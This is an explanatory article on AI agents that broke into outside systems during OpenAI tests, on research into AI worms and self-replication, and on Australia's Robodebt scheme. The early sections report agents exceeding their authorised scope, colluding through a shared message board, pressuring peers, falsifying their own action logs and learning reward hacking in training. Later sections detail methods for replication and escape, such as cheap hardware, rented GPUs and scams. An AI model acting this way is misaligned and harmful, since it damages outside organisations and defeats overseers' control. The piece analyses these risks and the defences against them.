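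### Other laboratories and other tests

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organisations, three in all, during tests. Those tests were misconfigured, so the case is weaker evidence of an agent's ability to defeat a barrier than the OpenAI one. It is about equally good evidence of an agent's readiness to act against a real company when nothing stops it.

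Companies that disclose break-ins seldom say how many uneventful runs took place alongside them. But AISI does give a total. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one run in twelve. The count includes anything the agent had no permission to do, so it can't be read as a rate of attacks on the scale of July's.

OpenAI describes its own case as an outlier, a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But rarity protects nobody who runs enough agents. If each of *N* agents has an independent chance *p* of starting something like the message board, the chance that at least one of them does so is

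*1 − (1 − p)^N*.

The actual rate is unknown, but if only one agent in 10,000 would do it, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents does is about 86%. Once that agent has posted its message, the others no longer have to come up with the idea themselves.

In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that its models attacked outside systems over 100 times less often when they had the instructions and software that its customers get. A hundredfold reduction would bring the 86% down to about 2%. This is a real improvement and a good argument for using the same protections inside the laboratory. But customers start far more than 20,000 agents. The word "outlier" also doesn't fit very well with a message board that agents set up in May and set up again within days of its removal in July.

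### "Rogue" or negligent?

Columbia University computer scientist Vishal Misra, security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade and the technology blog Techdirt attribute this to negligence rather than rogue AI. In their view, the agents were pursuing the goals that people gave them.

Much evidence supports the charge of negligence. OpenAI gave very persistent agents impossible tasks, turned off the filters, left out the monitors it used elsewhere and let all the agents share a service connected to the internet. It had seen the behaviour in May, June and early July. The word "rogue" is also rather convenient for OpenAI, because it draws attention to the model's power and away from the staff who saw an alarm and carried on.

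Others hold that the danger is harmful action nobody ordered, whatever people call it. OpenAI itself calls the attack a "warning shot" and describes dangerous actions "that no human directed". Cotra, one of the outside investigators, writes in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this warning shot "might be the last one we get".

These positions are largely compatible, because a developer can be negligent in containing an agent that is itself dangerous. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded alignment failed as much as security did. The only remaining disagreement is whether the agents were pursuing the goals they were given, and the answer depends on which goals one means.

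The agents had instructions to use one particular security hole in one particular program, and they disobeyed those instructions for days. But training had taught them that breaking rules could earn rewards. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received its reward. OpenAI found that such probing of forbidden systems became more common during a training run used to make the research model. If the agents' goal is defined as whatever earned rewards in training, they pursued it faithfully. The negligence theory is then correct, but the negligence lies in the training as well as in the sandbox, and a stronger sandbox would not remove the agents' tendency to probe forbidden systems.

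A rogue AI is usually defined as one that acts against its developers' intentions and is outside human control. The July agents clearly met the first condition. Whether they met the second depends on whether control means being able to stop a system or keeping watch over it. OpenAI could stop the agents throughout, but it did not keep watch over them until 20 July. Calling them "rogue" is therefore defensible if control means keeping watch, as long as the term isn't taken to mean that they had escaped permanently.

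### What the agents' reasoning shows

Transcripts have since contradicted Fortune's (2026) late-July report that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking". One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

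They also had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
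| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scoring program seemed to be the main reason for around 60 of the 100, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. This differs from OpenAI's first account, in which the models were looking for answers to the test. Most of them did look for answers, but many already had the flag and were searching for a way to make it seem honestly earned. No one has reported a motive of harming Hugging Face. The investigators did not have time to check the sorting closely, so the ranking of the reasons is more reliable than the exact numbers.

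Agents occasionally raised ethical objections, but these rarely changed anything. A few refused to join, one of them writing "clearly unethical. We won’t." During the mass break-in, one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. Another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent complied. In another case, an agent stopped because it had no permission to harm a real system. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if someone with authority had approved. Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

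The agents were also deceptive, though mainly towards machines. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent falsified the record of its own actions. All the cases the investigators found were small tests aimed at a grader the agent imagined. Agents also often wrote about getting past automated security checks, but they seldom wrote about hiding from people, and then only vaguely.

All this is good evidence that the agents had information that should have stopped them, and that they gave more weight to a test score and other agents' requests. It is weaker evidence about what caused the behaviour, because the reasoning a model writes before it acts may not include everything that influenced the action. The absence of written plans to deceive humans is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the agents would have written such plans down.

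The investigators couldn't read all the text in six days, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They found that the model often took the side of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, and it set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the data they examined came from the last week of that period. The review period excludes the first message board in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. The investigators took no payment and considered none of the unexplained deletions important to their conclusions. A commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI more harshly, saying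 it had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent inquiry. He wants AI companies to grant the kind of access that American crash investigators get, and wants the law to require it if necessary.

The investigators' remit did not include whether the agents would have done something worse to get a better score. The obvious way to find out is to run the research model again in a safer environment, with different tasks and incentives. But the investigators had no access to the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers didn't either.

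## AI worms, and what an escaped AI would need to survive

OpenAI could lock away the research model's weights because, as far as anyone knows, every copy was on OpenAI's own computers. After a full escape, a developer would no longer have that option, but the model would have to keep running after people noticed the escape. To do that, it would need a steady supply of computing power, which it could steal or pay for.

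Worms spread by breaking into computers and using them without permission. They are much older than language models. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days. People had written its method of attack in advance, so a single update was enough to keep it out of a computer. In an AI worm, a model works out a way into each machine it reaches, so no single update can stop it.

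### A worm in a network of 33 machines

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues showed in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that a small, freely available model could drive such a worm. They built a network of 33 virtual machines, cut off from the internet, to imitate a company's servers, office computers and small connected devices. Each machine had at least one security flaw that they had planted. In each of 15 runs, they started the worm on one attacking computer and left it alone for seven days.

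The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. Models of this size are bad at hacking. They repeat failed attempts, lose track of passwords they have found and write code with syntax errors.

The researchers made up for this with the software around the model. The software divides an attack into eight phases, from scanning the network to starting a copy, and checks that each phase has succeeded before starting the next. For every action, it queries the model separately to produce a plan, compare the plan with the record of failed attempts, choose the action, condense the result into a few facts, and judge whether the attack is making progress. After several failures in a row, the software makes the model try a different idea.

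A copy of the worm can install the model on a machine with a suitable GPU, while a copy on a weaker device sends its queries to a machine that already has the model. The copies also divide the targets among themselves and share stolen passwords.

On average, the worm identified the flaw on 31.3 of the 33 machines, took full control of 23.1 (70% of the network) and started a working copy on 20.4 (61.8%). The paper also says that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but that figure is the share of the machines whose flaw it had identified. The longest chains of copies ran to seven generations.

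A single attempt to take over a machine worked 44% of the time. When an attempt failed, the model had usually chosen the right attack but written faulty code for it. The worm spread as far as it did because other copies tried again. Four independent attempts would have about a 90% chance (1 − 0.56⁴) of at least one success. The attempts can't have been fully independent, since about ten machines in an average run were never taken over during the week.

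The spread was also slow, averaging about three machines a day. It kept a roughly steady pace and then levelled off, rather than speeding up as a self-copying population might be expected to.

Guan and colleagues added three machines with flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training. The worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The researchers' software gave it published information about the flaws, so it did not discover them itself. But an organisation that takes a month to install updates would be exposed to a worm that can use a security notice within days.

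The network was far easier to break into than a real one. Every machine had a way in, none ran antivirus software or any other active defence, and nobody was monitoring the network. A worm on a real network would spend much of its time trying to enter machines it couldn't, and each failed attempt would give somebody a chance to notice it. The researchers acknowledge these limits, and they deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding.

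The model was bad at installing its own software, so the researchers wrote tools that did most of the packaging and launching. With these tools, 88% of the copies worked. In the main runs, every copy sent its queries to one shared pool of GPUs instead of carrying the model with it, because the team had only 30 GPUs. A separate test of the complete transfer, model included, succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Each part of the worm therefore works, but nobody has yet run all the parts together across a whole network.

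Guan and colleagues claim that the worm has no single point of failure, because other copies keep running when defenders clean a machine. This is true of most machines, but only five of the 33 counted as having a GPU. A copy on a device without one, such as a camera, can do nothing unless it can query a model on another machine. If defenders found and cleaned all the GPU machines, and the worm had none elsewhere, the remaining copies would sit idle.

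### Fifteen television boxes

Powerful GPUs are expensive, so their owners have a reason to monitor them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (October 2026) asked whether a worm could do without such GPUs. Both work at Anthropic, on a team that tests models for dangerous abilities. They tested the parts a worm would need but did not build a complete one.

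One thing an escaped AI would need is somewhere to run. The team bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split the calculations of a model called Gemma4-26B-A4B across them. The model has 26 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word.

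At that rate, 10,000 tokens take about 7 hours. An agent can easily write that many during one awkward installation, and the 7 hours don't include the time the model needs to read the result of every command. The boxes were also all in one place. If, for illustration, they were in 15 different homes, each token had to pass through all of them in turn, and each hop added a twentieth of a second, the rate would fall to about 0.3 tokens a second. The distance between homes would therefore slow the model less than the boxes themselves do.

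An escaped AI would also need to get itself running on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, set up a working AI model on eight of nine types of machine, including tiny developer boards, Macs and a gaming PC. This is probably the most important difference from older botnets, whose developers had to adapt their software to each new kind of chip.

The team also let copies leave notes for their successors. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports a success rate of 45% in the first generation and as high as 84% in later ones. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* adds that this was the 9-billion-parameter model and that it reached 84% by the fifth generation. The model's weights stayed the same. The copies got better because they no longer had to rediscover what an earlier one had written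 down, which matters a great deal for a model that needs hours to write a few pages.

### The model that copied was not the model it copied

The test that came closest to a worm used eight virtual Android devices in Google's cloud. An agent on the first device had to find another, transfer the files, start a model there and repeat. GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

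Zhou and Freeman left the devices without passwords, so the agent hardly had to break in. That's a reasonable way to test copying separately from hacking, but the result is almost no help in estimating how many real devices such a worm could enter.

The other simplification is more serious. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it couldn't fit on the devices it was spreading to. It ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, which has about a hundredth as many parameters. The copies were therefore much weaker, and no model that small has completed the sequence. If memory needs grow in line with parameters, GLM-5.2 would need about 430 TV boxes, compared with 15 for a smaller model, and would run even more slowly.

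Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close soon. They say that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026. That date is an extrapolation, and the tests used unprotected devices, so a small model that passes them would still have to get into devices whose owners had set a password.

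### Earlier replication scores

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published a similar experiment in May 2026. It instructed models to break into another computer on a test network and install a copy of an AI model there. Here too, large commercial models installed the files of a different model, the open-weight Qwen. Euronews (2026) reports success rates of 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. About a year earlier, the best results were 6% for Anthropic's models and zero for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

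Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compares such test environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Palisade had planted the flaws deliberately. O'Reilly also points out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new machine would be conspicuous.

AISI's RepliBench test breaks replication down into components, such as obtaining computing power, copying a model onto it and keeping access afterwards. The first seven models tested were good at obtaining computing power, for example at navigating a cloud provider's website, but weak at the other two. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later put the success rate on its replication tests at about 60% for the best models of 2025, up from 5% in 2023, but the institute still thought a real-world attempt would probably fail. It also warns that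 a model could pass every component but be unable to do them all in sequence, a problem Zhou and Freeman found in small models.

The scores are rising quickly in every series, so it will soon be wrong to dismiss self-replication because last year's models failed at it. However, these scores come from networks that researchers made easy to enter.

### Whether it counts as a worm

Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who has studied worms since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to arrive. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he calls it "a completely open question" whether they will take the form that Anthropic describes or do as much damage.

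Bailey draws a comparison with Mirai, a botnet of routers, cameras and other household devices. In 2016 it hit Dyn, a company that ran part of the internet's directory system, and knocked Amazon, PayPal and Twitter offline for many users. Mirai already ran on several kinds of chip, but each new kind required human work. Bailey agrees that AI could automate this work, though he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated it convincingly. He expects AI to change the economics of attack and defence and "redistribute" the labour of building a botnet, but not to add anything fundamentally new.

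He also considers "self-replicating" the wrong term, because an ordinary worm puts a full copy of itself on each machine, whereas Anthropic split its model across many machines. Bailey thinks a real AI botnet would instead leave a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network.

This distinction affects what defenders should look for. If every device held a complete worm, cleaning one would make no difference to the others. But in Bailey's version, as in the June experiment, most infected devices depend on a few that run the model.

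Chris Canal is more worried. He runs EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models for laboratories and governments, and his forecast is only a little later than Anthropic's. He would have picked the summer of 2027 as the time to be "really worried", but he says Anthropic may know more about coming models than he does. He also says there is no robust way to build a safeguard into an open-weight model that would stop it from acting as a worm.

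Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the study. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thinks the scenario is worth considering but warns against treating it as a prediction. She describes the likelihood as "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

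Martin's remark is fair about the headline claim about months, which rests on a trend line, but less fair about the experiments. Anthropic itself disclosed the missing passwords and the oversized model, and critics have mostly relied on those disclosures.

### Seventeen doublings

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies of an AI worm to double over days. They based their estimate of how far it could spread on Kimwolf, a conventional botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly off-brand TV boxes. According to AFP, they call the estimate rough because it comes from one type of device and one botnet, and nobody has independently verified the work.

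As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose that a worm starts with one group of 15 boxes and that each group takes three days to make another. Two million devices make up about 133,000 groups, which is 17 doublings from one. With no clean-up, the worm would reach that size in 51 days.

The worm may need longer than three days. At 0.39 tokens a second, a group produces about 101,000 tokens in that time, or about 6,700 for each of the 15 new boxes it has to capture. That is plenty to run a script that already works on that type of box, but very little to work out why a script has failed. A worm of this kind would therefore do best on millions of identical devices, where its ability to improvise is least useful.

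Clean-up changes the picture much more than speed does. Let *s* be the chance that a group survives the three days it needs for its next copy. On average it then makes

*R = s / (1 − s)*

copies before it is lost, and the number of groups is multiplied by 2*s* every three days.

| Chance of surviving three days | Average copies per group | Time from 15 devices to 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No limit | 51 days |
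| 90% | 9 | 60 days |
| 75% | 3 | 87 days |
| 60% | 1.5 | 194 days |
| 50% | 1 | No growth |
| 40% | 0.67 | The worm dies out |

If each group makes fewer than one copy on average, every generation tends to be smaller than the last. At 0.67 copies per group, a single starting group leads to an average of three groups in total, counting itself, before the worm dies out. Defenders can stop the worm without finding every infected device if they remove groups faster than the groups can copy themselves, and a slow worm gives them time to do so.

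A model split over many devices is also fragile. If each box has a 5% chance of being unplugged within three days, the chance that all 15 boxes in a group stay on is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. The worm would shrink even if no defender acted. Its makers could add spare boxes to each group, but then each copy would take longer to make.

Very few people check whether their TV box is infected, and Kimwolf infected two million devices even though they had owners. Security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that many such devices can't be patched, and that the only fix for a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one. A group of boxes that nobody checks could stay infected for months.

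The most practical place to act is therefore the internet provider. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* lists signs that could reveal a worm, such as files of several gigabytes arriving on a newly infected device and unusual traffic between machines. The files may not stand out much. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the 26-billion-parameter model takes up 13 gigabytes, or less than one gigabyte for each of the 15 boxes, and TV boxes are made to play films, which can be larger. Constant traffic between TV boxes in unrelated homes is much more unusual, and a worm can reduce it only by spreading more slowly.

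Anthropic suggests that internet providers notify infected customers and restrict them to a short list of safe websites until they fix the problem. Providers did this against Mirai, and according to Engadget it was very effective. Anthropic also points to Britain, which has banned easily guessed default passwords on connected devices. Both measures also work against ordinary botnets, so they are worth having even if AI worms never appear.

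At 0.39 tokens a second per group, two million boxes would generate about 52,000 tokens a second in total, but adding groups would not make any one group faster. Such a worm could attempt many simple break-ins at once. It couldn't conduct a fast, complicated attack like the one on Hugging Face or run a model of that class. It could still flood a website with traffic, as Mirai did, because that takes no intelligence.

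### Renting instead of stealing

A model that needs a data centre can't run on TV boxes, but it might rent space in a data centre. Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes describe how this could happen in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which METR published in 2024. (Wijk later co-wrote the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.) They found no decisive barrier at any of the scenario's four steps.

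First, the weights must leave the developer's control, which happens at release for an open-weight model. Copying out a one-terabyte closed model at one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours if nothing slows the transfer.

The agents then need money. Clymer and colleagues thought that agents could earn it through online crime, particularly by posing as a boss or supplier and asking a company to make a payment. This scam already brings human criminals large sums and requires little more than convincing emails. Zhou and Freeman suggest that an agent could also earn money honestly by selling its services on a freelancing website.

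For example, a one-terabyte model fits on 16 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which cost $960 a day to rent at an assumed $2.50 per GPU per hour. If a copy of the model earns $1,200 a day, it has $240 left after rent. If a new copy needs a week's rent, $6,720, before it earns anything, the first copy can pay for a second one after 28 days. If the first copy earns only $950 a day, it can't cover its own rent and will run out of money. A compressed model would be cheaper to run, but each copy would still have to earn more than it costs.

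Earning enough to survive gets harder as an escaped AI's copies multiply, because they compete with each other and with human criminals for the same victims. There is also little evidence that agents can earn money reliably, as JadePuffer's botched extortion suggests.

The agents would also need hardware. They could rent GPUs from cloud companies or buy their own, and ordinary gaming cards are enough for smaller models. A purchased card, however, needs a physical location and someone to plug it in. An agent with money could hire a person to do this, perhaps without revealing that it is an AI, but that person could also switch the machine off.

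Finally, the agents have to avoid being shut down. In METR's scenario, they spread over many small, hidden groups of computers, so the authorities would have to find every group to stop them. A group that escapes notice can rebuild the others if it still has the weights and some money. But small, scattered groups can't run the largest models well, and constantly changing accounts and suppliers takes effort that an agent could otherwise use to earn money.

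Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of new technologies, describes a shorter version of this scenario in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*. An AI system bends the rules to reach its goal, contacts a cloud company and finds a way to run there. Either it pays for the service or the people paying don't know it is there. "They can't unplug you," he says. It then hacks more hardware or finds money, for instance in Bitcoin.

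In Aguirre's version, an agent copies itself to another machine because it judges that this would help with its task. Nobody has to steal the model, and no criminal has to control it. The July agents make this easier to imagine, since they took over other people's servers to get a test score, but none of them is known to have set up a copy of its model outside OpenAI. Aguirre's last point is too strong, because the cloud company owns the machine and can switch it off, whoever is paying, once it knows of a reason to.

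John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Gulf News that the idea is "completely unrealistic" for the most capable current models, because they need massive data centres and few places could host them. This is a good argument against thousands of copies suddenly appearing, but a weaker one against a single copy. Two ordinary servers with eight GPUs each have enough memory to hold GLM-5.2, and many companies rent out such machines.

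### Amodei's forecast

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, Gulf News reports. The warning came in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for slower AI development. Geo News quotes him calling the result "a persistent botnet", which he thought could cause billions of dollars in damage.

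Two claims are mixed together here, and the evidence for them differs greatly. A persistent botnet that uses AI is plausible between March and September 2027, Amodei's period. Canal's guess falls within that period, and the designers of the "Skynet" campaign already wanted an agent that would fund itself from what it stole.

There is no public evidence that an AI could take over the entire internet. Anthropic's own study, published a month later, used as its model a botnet of two million devices, well under a thousandth of those online. The rest are on networks with different equipment and administrators, so being able to break into off-brand TV boxes does little to help an attacker reach a bank's servers. Zhou and Freeman suggest that later replicators might move on to data centres, but they have not tested this.

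Amodei's figure for the damage is less far-fetched, because an attacker can disrupt much of the internet without capturing it. Mirai needed to overwhelm only one company that many others depended on. In 2024 a faulty update from a single security firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, without any attacker. A botnet aimed at a supplier like these could do enormous harm without coming close to taking over the internet.

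Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public soon after the study appeared, and a company that sells powerful AI may benefit if people think AI is very powerful. Canal doubts that this was the motive and thinks the companies really do fear each other's recklessness. Neither explanation helps to decide whether the forecast is too early.

### Cutting off the computers and the money

If a model runs on rented computers, the companies that rent them out and process the payments can intervene. Three kinds of control are discussed most often.

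**Customer checks.** A cloud company can demand proof of identity before it rents out powerful GPUs. Large providers already tend to limit how many a new customer can use, partly to avoid unpaid bills. An agent can fill in the forms, given what AISI found about models and cloud websites. It is harder to pass a check that matches documents to a living person or to a registered company with real directors. Criminals get round such checks with stolen identities and hired front men. An agent could do the same, but each false identity costs money and can fail.

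These checks work only if smaller companies apply them too, because an agent turned away by one provider can try another. They also miss Aguirre's second possibility, a genuine customer who doesn't know what is running in his account. His bill is more likely to alert him. A small firm will notice an extra $960 a day fairly soon, but a large one might take months unless its provider warns it about sudden changes in use.

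Banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges can freeze a suspected criminal's accounts. No company can freeze Bitcoin that its owner holds directly, but most landlords, hardware shops and electricity suppliers want ordinary money, so the owner has to convert the coins through an exchange or a willing middleman. An agent that can pay only a week's rent at a time is particularly vulnerable. A human gang can wait out a frozen account, but a model stops running when it has no money for computing. Its files may survive in cheap storage, and another copy that is still running could use them to restart it.

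Some policy researchers want powerful AI chips to report roughly where they are. A server at a known location would send the chip a signal, and the delay before the reply would set an upper limit on the chip's distance. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This could reveal chips that have been smuggled to another country or gone missing, but it wouldn't identify the user or the program that is running. A rogue model on legitimately rented chips would look normal, and gaming cards and TV boxes wouldn't have the system at all.

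Together these measures would make it hard for an escaped AI to keep running on rented computers, especially if it is one of the largest models, which can run in the fewest places. They do far less against a worm, which needs neither an account nor money. A third design is the easiest to stop. Its agents use stolen keys to run on a commercial AI company's models, so the company can cancel the keys and refuse the requests.

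Combinations of these designs are more likely than any pure one, at least for now. In Anthropic's test, a large model on its own server spread small models to weak devices. A criminal who copied this design today would have to rent or hijack a server with well over a dozen GPUs. Closing the server account would stop the copying, though the small models already installed would keep running. If small models reach GLM-5.2's level, the worm won't need the server. Cloud companies and banks would then have no account to close, and stopping the worm would be up to internet providers and the manufacturers of future devices like the $55 box.

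## Robodebt: enforcement without a human check

Unlike AI worms, automated enforcement has already harmed people on a large scale. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The software was very simple. It used no language model or AI agent, and its central calculation was a division by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.

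A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (Attorney-General's Department, *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report*, 2023).

### From tax record to debt collector

Australians on unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, because the law bases each fortnight's payment on that fortnight's income. The tax office, however, held only the annual totals that employers had reported. Robodebt compared the two sets of records in four steps:

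1. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, matched its own records with the tax office's annual figures.
2. If the annual figure was higher than the earnings a person had reported, the department sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct it.
3. If the person didn't reply, or couldn't document what they had earned in each fortnight, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.
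4. The department treated the difference as a debt and began to collect it.

Officials had seldom averaged incomes before Robodebt. When they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the person's earnings had been regular. Robodebt averaged people's incomes without such evidence. It also reversed the burden of proof by making recipients show that they had not been overpaid, often with payslips from years earlier.

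In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them. The scheme treated silence much like an admission of debt, although people had many innocent reasons for not responding. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions disability and distress. UTS (2023), a university in Sydney, points out that the letters didn't explain the basis of the debt, so people who wanted to object had little information to use.

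The department could take repayments out of a person's current benefit, charge interest and stop debtors from leaving the country. It also passed some debts to private collectors.

### A false debt, worked through

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. She then loses her job, claims benefit from January to June and correctly reports that she earns nothing. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight.

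| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging shows | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$50 |

Her annual income is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, which averages A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income, her benefit would have been A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$50. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights in which she received the benefit, or A$5,850 in total. With the 10% penalty that the scheme could add, she gets a bill for A$6,435 even though she owes nothing.

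A man who earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, and hid it while he drew the same benefit from January, really would owe A$5,850. The tax office would have the same A$26,000 on file for him as for the honest claimant, so no calculation based on that figure can distinguish the two. A mismatch between the records is a good reason to ask whether someone owes money, but it doesn't establish that they do.

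Averaging works only for people with steady earnings, which few people on benefits have. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the method for the Commission, writes in Austaxpolicy that students are particularly exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He warned about averaging in 2017 and, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

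The department had tested the method in 2014, before the scheme began. Just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, though this doesn't mean that 95% of the people owed nothing.

The department defended its accuracy by pointing out that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate. Both figures are shares of letters sent, so neither measures how many of the debts were real. From mid-2017 to mid-2020, somewhere between 52% and 66% of the debts involved averaging.

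### What it cost

*Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report that called for the Royal Commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or around A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, evidently using a broader count.

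The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion. The Commission put the actual savings at A$406 million and the cost of running and dismantling the scheme at A$971 million, for a net loss of A$565 million. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them under the scheme, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

The government cancelled or refunded the debts based on averaging, and settled a class action in 2021. The settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. More than half of the recipients got less than A$300, and a quarter got less than A$50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

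According to SBS, the Royal Commission then uncovered evidence not reflected in the first settlement, and the claimants' lawyers appealed. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland called this the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. Legal and administrative costs bring the new settlement to as much as A$548.5 million.

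About 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement, so the average payment will be A$3,800. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

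### Five years of warnings

In 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that debts calculated from averaged income might not be consistent with the law. In January 2015 an official there strongly advised against the whole proposal.

The Department of Human Services dealt with the objection by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its brief to the minister. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The Commission found that this was apt to mislead Cabinet. It also found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question. Morrison rejects the finding.

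More warnings came after the letters went out. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in 2016 that the process couldn't gather the information it needed, and in January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department. On 8 March 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful because it didn't provide enough evidence of a debt. The department didn't appeal, but kept using averaging. When a consulting firm had nearly finished a critical report, the head of the department decided not to accept it. In August 2018 an outside law firm delivered draft advice on whether averaging was lawful, but the department that had requested it paid the bill and never had the advice finalised.

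Robodebt ended through court challenges that Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato brought against their debts in 2019. In September, the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, gave an opinion that undermined the scheme. On 19 November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

### Why it lasted

Much of the Commission's explanation concerns politicians and officials rather than computers. Ministers wanted savings, and the scheme could not deliver the promised sums without averaging. Officials were afraid to deliver bad news, and some concealed the legal problem. When the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme in 2017, officials first withheld the 2014 advice from him and then gave him a false account of how they had dealt with that advice. Ministers later cited his report to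 defend the scheme. Politicians had also talked about welfare fraud for years, although there was very little of it, so the public had little sympathy for people who complained.

Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests another cause, people's tendency to trust the output of automated systems. That may well explain why some staff and recipients accepted the debts. But it is a poor explanation of what happened at the top, because trusting a machine too much would not lead people to edit the word "averaging" out of a document.

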